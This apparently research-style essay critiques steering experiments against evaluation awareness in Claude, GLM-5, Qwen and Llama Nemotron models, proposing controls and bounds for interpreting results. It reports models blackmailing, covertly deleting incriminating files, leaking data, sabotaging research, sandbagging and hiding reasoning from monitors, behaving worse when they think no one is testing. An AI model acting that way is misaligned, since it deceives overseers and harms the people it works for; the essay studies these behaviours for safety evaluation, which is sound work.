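Anthropic describes a filter for garbled text but no test of whether the steered model could still do ordinary work as an agent. It also doesn't report how many transcripts were excluded for each vector, so readers can't work out how much the exclusions could have changed the rates.

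Damage from the steering might also explain some of the misbehaviour. In the trade-secrets scenario, the steered model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing the decision. Unsteered models that misbehave usually do discuss it. Anthropic suggests the steering may have led the model to take every available action without thinking about the ethics, or may have "degraded its reasoning capabilities somewhat".

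Anthropic repeated the honeypot and sabotage tests on a version of the model from partway through training, which occasionally misbehaved even without steering. Steering raised its misbehaviour much more than the final model's, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model in ways that don't depend on evaluation awareness. That seems plausible, and the result also shows that the procedure can detect a large effect. But the earlier version may have been easier to disrupt, even at the same steering strengths.

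### Later Claude models

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the training scenarios that resembled honeypots and set the steering strength more systematically. It steered at the middle layer with a vector a quarter as long as the average activation there. This was roughly the strongest steering that kept garbled and strange outputs negligible.

In automated audits, where another model invents scenarios and probes for bad behaviour, steering reduced mentions of testing and modestly increased misbehaviour. This time, random features had similar but weaker effects. Anthropic concludes that some of the increase, though probably not all, was a general effect of steering. There was no change in the research-sabotage test or in a test on framing someone for a crime. Blackmail rose slightly under some evaluation vectors but not under random features.

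Anthropic judges that evaluation awareness affects Opus 4.5's behaviour noticeably less than Sonnet 4.5's, but warns that the two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable. An effectively weaker intervention could also produce a smaller effect. Hua points out in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that Anthropic steered only one layer and didn't bring mentions of testing close to zero. Hua also notes that some data points had fewer than 100 observations and wonders whether the missing ones were incoherent.

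A commenter replied that even if steering eliminated these mentions, the model might still recognize tests without talking about them. Hua expects recognition to decline along with the mentions, especially when the vector comes from contrasting prompts rather than from examples of a model talking about tests. Both positions are reasonable, and deciding between them requires a measurement other than the model's own words.

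Such a measurement is most clearly needed for models that seldom mention testing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open-weight models in similar scenarios, reports in its abstract that most of them almost never did. A count of such remarks is then near zero even without steering, so it can't show whether steering worked.

In the next report, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the random features used as controls with vectors from pairs of similar sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Steering against evaluation awareness made the model somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from a developer, but had limited effects on other tests.

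*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes further results for this model. Under the most effective vector, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than unsteered Opus 4.5 but less often than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. The control vectors had much smaller effects. Anthropic also estimated awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't express, using an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. In the blackmail test, the estimate was very high without steering. This is closer to the measurement called for in Hua's exchange, although the oracle can make mistakes too.

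Newer models fit the same broad pattern. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering increased the model's cooperation with misuse and had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions testing significantly more than earlier models did, but reports only modest effects on behaviour.

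Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives another reason not to rely on what a model writes. Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model with these abilities could also be aware of a test without mentioning it, so its silence is weaker evidence that steering has removed that awareness.

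### A vector about bookshelves

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's procedure on GLM-5, a model with public weights, using a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary by Smith, describes the results. The team steered every layer at once, as Anthropic had for Opus 4.6, and tried many control vectors from unrelated sentences. One pair of sentences differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top or bottom shelf.

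The bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none and to many remarks about being in a test. The effects could also reverse as steering strength increased.

The team monitored scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, to check that steering hadn't badly damaged the model. BFCL is a sensible choice because an agent needs to use tools to carry out a plan. But neither tests whether a model can still understand a long scenario and weigh the consequences of its actions, which it must do to blackmail someone.

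Smith goes too far in concluding that unrelated vectors are an invalid baseline, because these vectors showed how easily this model's behaviour changes, which is what a control is for. The result does undermine the assumption that one or two unrelated vectors will have no effect. It also shows why experimenters should test both signs of a control. Neither sign is the natural choice for a vector about trains or books, and an experimenter who had steered only towards the top shelf would have seen no blackmail.

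A less damaging explanation for the bookshelf result is that the vector happens to overlap with whatever GLM-5 uses to represent evaluations, and so acted as an evaluation vector. This is plausible because the vector changed blackmail and mentions of testing in opposite directions. The cosine between the bookshelf and evaluation vectors would be a quick first check. A stronger check would be to remove the shared part from the bookshelf vector and test whether the rest still changes the blackmail rate.

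This explanation probably can't cover every result. According to Smith, a single vector could reduce mentions of testing and also reduce misbehaviour in the runs without such mentions. If awareness were the only thing holding misbehaviour back, reducing awareness should not have reduced misbehaviour. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real differences between behaviour in tests and elsewhere, but advises caution about safety claims based on them.

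### Steering towards an automated grader

In a September 2026 experiment, researchers changed what Qwen3.6-27B represents about who will grade its work. They built a vector from 270 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt said a script would check the answer and the other said a person would evaluate it. In simulated office scenarios, steering towards the script made the model more likely to kill someone or leak confidential information, and steering towards the person made it less likely to.

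A reader repeated the experiment and added a control, a vector of the same length with random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. These are the rates of misbehaviour when the reader steered along each vector in both directions:

| Scenario | Strength | Towards person | Towards script | Random vector, negative | Random vector, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 0.1 | 54% | 88% | 66% | 72% |
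| Killing | 0.3 | 14% | 84% | 54% | 36% |
| Leaking | 0.1 | 72% | 88% | 78% | 62% |
| Leaking | 0.3 | 34% | 92% | 94% | 48% |

In the killing scenario, the grader vector has a much larger effect than the random one. In the leaking scenario at strength 0.3, reversing the random vector changes the rate by 46 points, close to the 58 points for the grader vector. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 runs for each. If so, chance probably doesn't explain the 46-point difference, though it could explain the 16-point difference at strength 0.1.

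At strength 0.3, one sign of the random vector would have made the model look more dangerous on leaking, and the other would have made it look safer on both tests. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, stayed between 84% and 86% under the random vector, so a simple benchmark check would not have flagged it. One random vector is not enough to show how unusual this behaviour is.

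The grader vector may also not represent quite what its name suggests. The prompts differed both in who would grade the answer, a script or a person, and in what the grader would reward, correctness or overall quality. The reader separated these two parts and found that, at strength 0.3, reversing the "who" part changed leaking by only 8 points, while reversing the "what" part changed it by 54. The vectors that developers use against evaluation awareness could similarly mix several ideas, such as whether a situation is fictional and whether anyone would be harmed.

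In the original experiment's capability tests, steering in either direction slightly lowered scores on competition mathematics. Strong steering towards the person also made the model more likely to give answers in the wrong format or to chat about a problem without committing to an answer, so part of the apparent loss came from how it answered.

### A model trained to behave differently in tests

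Steering against evaluation awareness has a positive control. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters to behave differently when it recognises a test. The training documents described the model as using Python type hints (notes in a program that state what kind of data each part expects) during evaluations but not in real use. Steering then made the model behave in tests as it did in real use.

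A damaged model might leave out type hints by accident, so damage could produce part of the result. But Hua says the team also made models show their test behaviour on prompts that would normally bring out their behaviour in real use. Damage is unlikely to do this, because the model would have to add correct type hints.

The control is less informative about serious misbehaviour. Leaving out type hints takes no planning, whereas blackmail requires a model to find a secret, see how to use it and write a persuasive threat. Steering too mild to disrupt the first task might still disrupt the second. A closer control would be a model trained to carry out a harmless multi-step plan, such as moving particular files and hiding the evidence, only when it believes that no one is testing it. If steering makes the model carry out the plan in tests as often as it does in real use, the method works for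 behaviour of that complexity.

### How damage can mislead in both directions

Let r be the rate at which the model would misbehave if it were undamaged and unaware of the test. Let a be the share of runs in which the steered model could still carry out the harmful plan, and e the rate at which damage alone produces actions that look harmful. The observed rate is then roughly

observed = a × r + e.

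Suppose the observed rate is 3%. The model might try to carry out the plan in 10% of runs but succeed in only 30% of those attempts. Or it might never try, and delete files by accident in 3% of runs. The 3% figure would make the model look safer than it is in the first case and more dangerous than it is in the second.

An experimenter can estimate a by giving the steered model a harmless task with the same steps. For the trade-secrets scenario, the task could be to delete some outdated files during the maintenance window. If the model normally succeeds in 95% of attempts but in only 30% under steering, a lack of misbehaviour is weak evidence that it wouldn't misbehave.

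The experimenter can estimate e by keeping the scenario but removing the motive. The files are still there and the maintenance window still leaves no log, but the model has done nothing wrong, so it has nothing to hide. A model that takes every available action will delete files here too. If a model deletes files in 9% of runs with a motive and 4% without one, and completes the harmless task 80% of the time, then r is about (9% − 4%)/0.8, or 6%.

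For a null result, the upper limit must also be divided by a. Zero cases in 100 runs gives a limit of about 3% if the model can always carry out the plan, but about 10% if it can do so only 30% of the time. These corrections are rough, because damage may affect a harmful plan and its harmless version differently. Reading some transcripts would help, because a model that misbehaves in pursuit of its goal should delete the files that incriminate it, whereas an erratic one should also delete files that don't.

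### Whether this steering is still informative

The case for continuing is fairly strong. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments revealed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed, and ten random features did not produce it. The experiments also gave Anthropic a reason to change how it trained Opus 4.5. The method has worked on a model built to behave differently in tests, and the team that found the bookshelf effect doesn't think the original findings are mere artefacts.

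In online discussions of these experiments, critics have objected that steering turns a leading model into a weaker one. If dangerous behaviour requires high intelligence, the steered model may be too weak to show it, and a good result would apply only to that weaker model. Others have answered that developers can compare against control vectors that lower performance equally, and that a small loss of ability doesn't matter much if misbehaviour changes gradually with ability. The critics doubt that the change is gradual, because they expect some models to behave well until they are capable enough to succeed at something worse. A single new release could cross that threshold. Better controls can separate the effect of awareness from the effect of damage, but the steered model would still lack the ability that steering removed.

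*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports that larger models had a narrower range of strengths at which steering worked without damaging the output. Its author steered models against facts they clearly knew, and suspects that a vague inference, such as whether a conversation is a test, may be easier to suppress. If the range keeps shrinking as models grow, more of these experiments will have no strength at which a null result can be interpreted.

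The steering might also create the suspicion it is supposed to remove. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to detect steering vectors, so a steered model might notice them and reasonably infer that it is in an experiment. A model without that training probably detects much less, but few developers report checking whether their models notice steering.

Even a real increase in misbehaviour under steering doesn't show how the model will act in use. Anthropic suggests that thinking about tests might remind Sonnet 4.5 of its principles, and that it may help Opus 4.6 recognise attempts at misuse. If the model also considers whether it is being tested when a real user makes a suspicious request, steering removes a safeguard it would normally have.

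The method seems more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. An increase well beyond what matched controls produce is worth investigating, whatever its cause. Finding no increase is informative only if the experiment could have detected one, and developers have seldom shown that theirs could.

More realistic tests avoid some of these problems because they leave the model unaltered. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) tested whether models sabotage safety research and found no sabotage. None of the models could reliably distinguish the test records from those of real use. Damage from steering can't explain that null result. But some models often refused the tasks, and those runs shouldn't count as valid trials.

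### What each kind of evidence allows

The table gives the strongest wording that each kind of evidence supports. Each row assumes that the expected behaviour or ability did not appear.

| Evidence | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| The intervention broke the model or failed to change its target, or nobody checked | No conclusion |
| The intervention changed its target and the model stayed intact, but there was no relevant positive control or usable count of valid trials | Not shown at this dose |
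| The checks above succeeded, a similar positive control worked, and the number of valid trials is known | Rate below a stated bound, in situations like those tested |
| An intact model failed despite varied prompts and training, and the same methods recovered a known hidden ability in a similar model | Capacity probably absent |

The third wording describes propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, and the fourth describes capacities. Neither is a stronger version of the other. A model that never sabotages its work may still be able to. More training may also teach a model something it can't do today.

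Developers sometimes choose the weakest wording themselves. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could time a harmful action to avoid detection, but judged that it had failed to bring out the model's full ability, enough to undermine its confidence in the results. When a version of Mythos 5.1 scored high on a simulated influence campaign, Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets. The same standard should apply when a result is reassuring.

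**Null result on a dangerous capability.** Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.5 was hiding knowledge of biology. It steered the model against evaluation awareness and against refusal while the model answered questions from LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test of practical biology. Neither kind of steering significantly changed the scores, so it probably hadn't destroyed much of the knowledge the test measures.

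The experiment was preliminary, and Anthropic doesn't describe a positive control, such as a model with locked biology knowledge whose score rises under the same steering. The result therefore supports only the claim that steering at the tested strength revealed no hidden ability on these questions. Without an equivalence test, it also can't rule out a modest change.

The result can't support "capacity probably absent" for dangerous biology. If steering fails to raise a score, the model may already be showing everything it knows, which could be a great deal. Anthropic also tested versions of the model without safety training and had another model check 1,000 transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance, but it accepts that this check would probably have missed subtle, unspoken sandbagging. To claim that the ability is absent, evaluators would need low scores on the dangerous tasks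 themselves, followed by failed attempts to recover the ability. Those attempts should include training, which worked far better than noise in the auditing game.

Steering didn't change the same model's result on the research-sabotage test, which measures propensity. Anthropic has more of the required evidence here, because it kept garbled outputs negligible and steering reduced mentions of testing. The slight rise in blackmail also shows that the same kind of steering can affect a similar test, although such a small effect is a weak positive control. Without an estimate of how often the steered model could still have completed the sabotage, "not shown at this dose" is the safest wording here too.

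Suppose Anthropic repeated the test with a strong positive control and found no sabotage in 100 runs. If the model still mentioned testing in 40 of them, only the other 60 could show how it behaves when unaware of a test, and the upper limit on its sabotage rate would be 4.9%. If the steered model could complete a harmless version of the task only 80% of the time, the limit would rise to about 6%. Anthropic could then write that the model sabotages research in fewer than about 6% of situations like these when it doesn't appear to recognise a test. The 60 runs might still be unusual, and the model might have recognised some tests without mentioning it.

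Whether 6% is low enough depends on how the developer plans to use the model. That figure would offer little reassurance about a model that works on thousands of research tasks a day, because even one successful act of sabotage per thousand tasks could be serious. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 valid runs with no cases.
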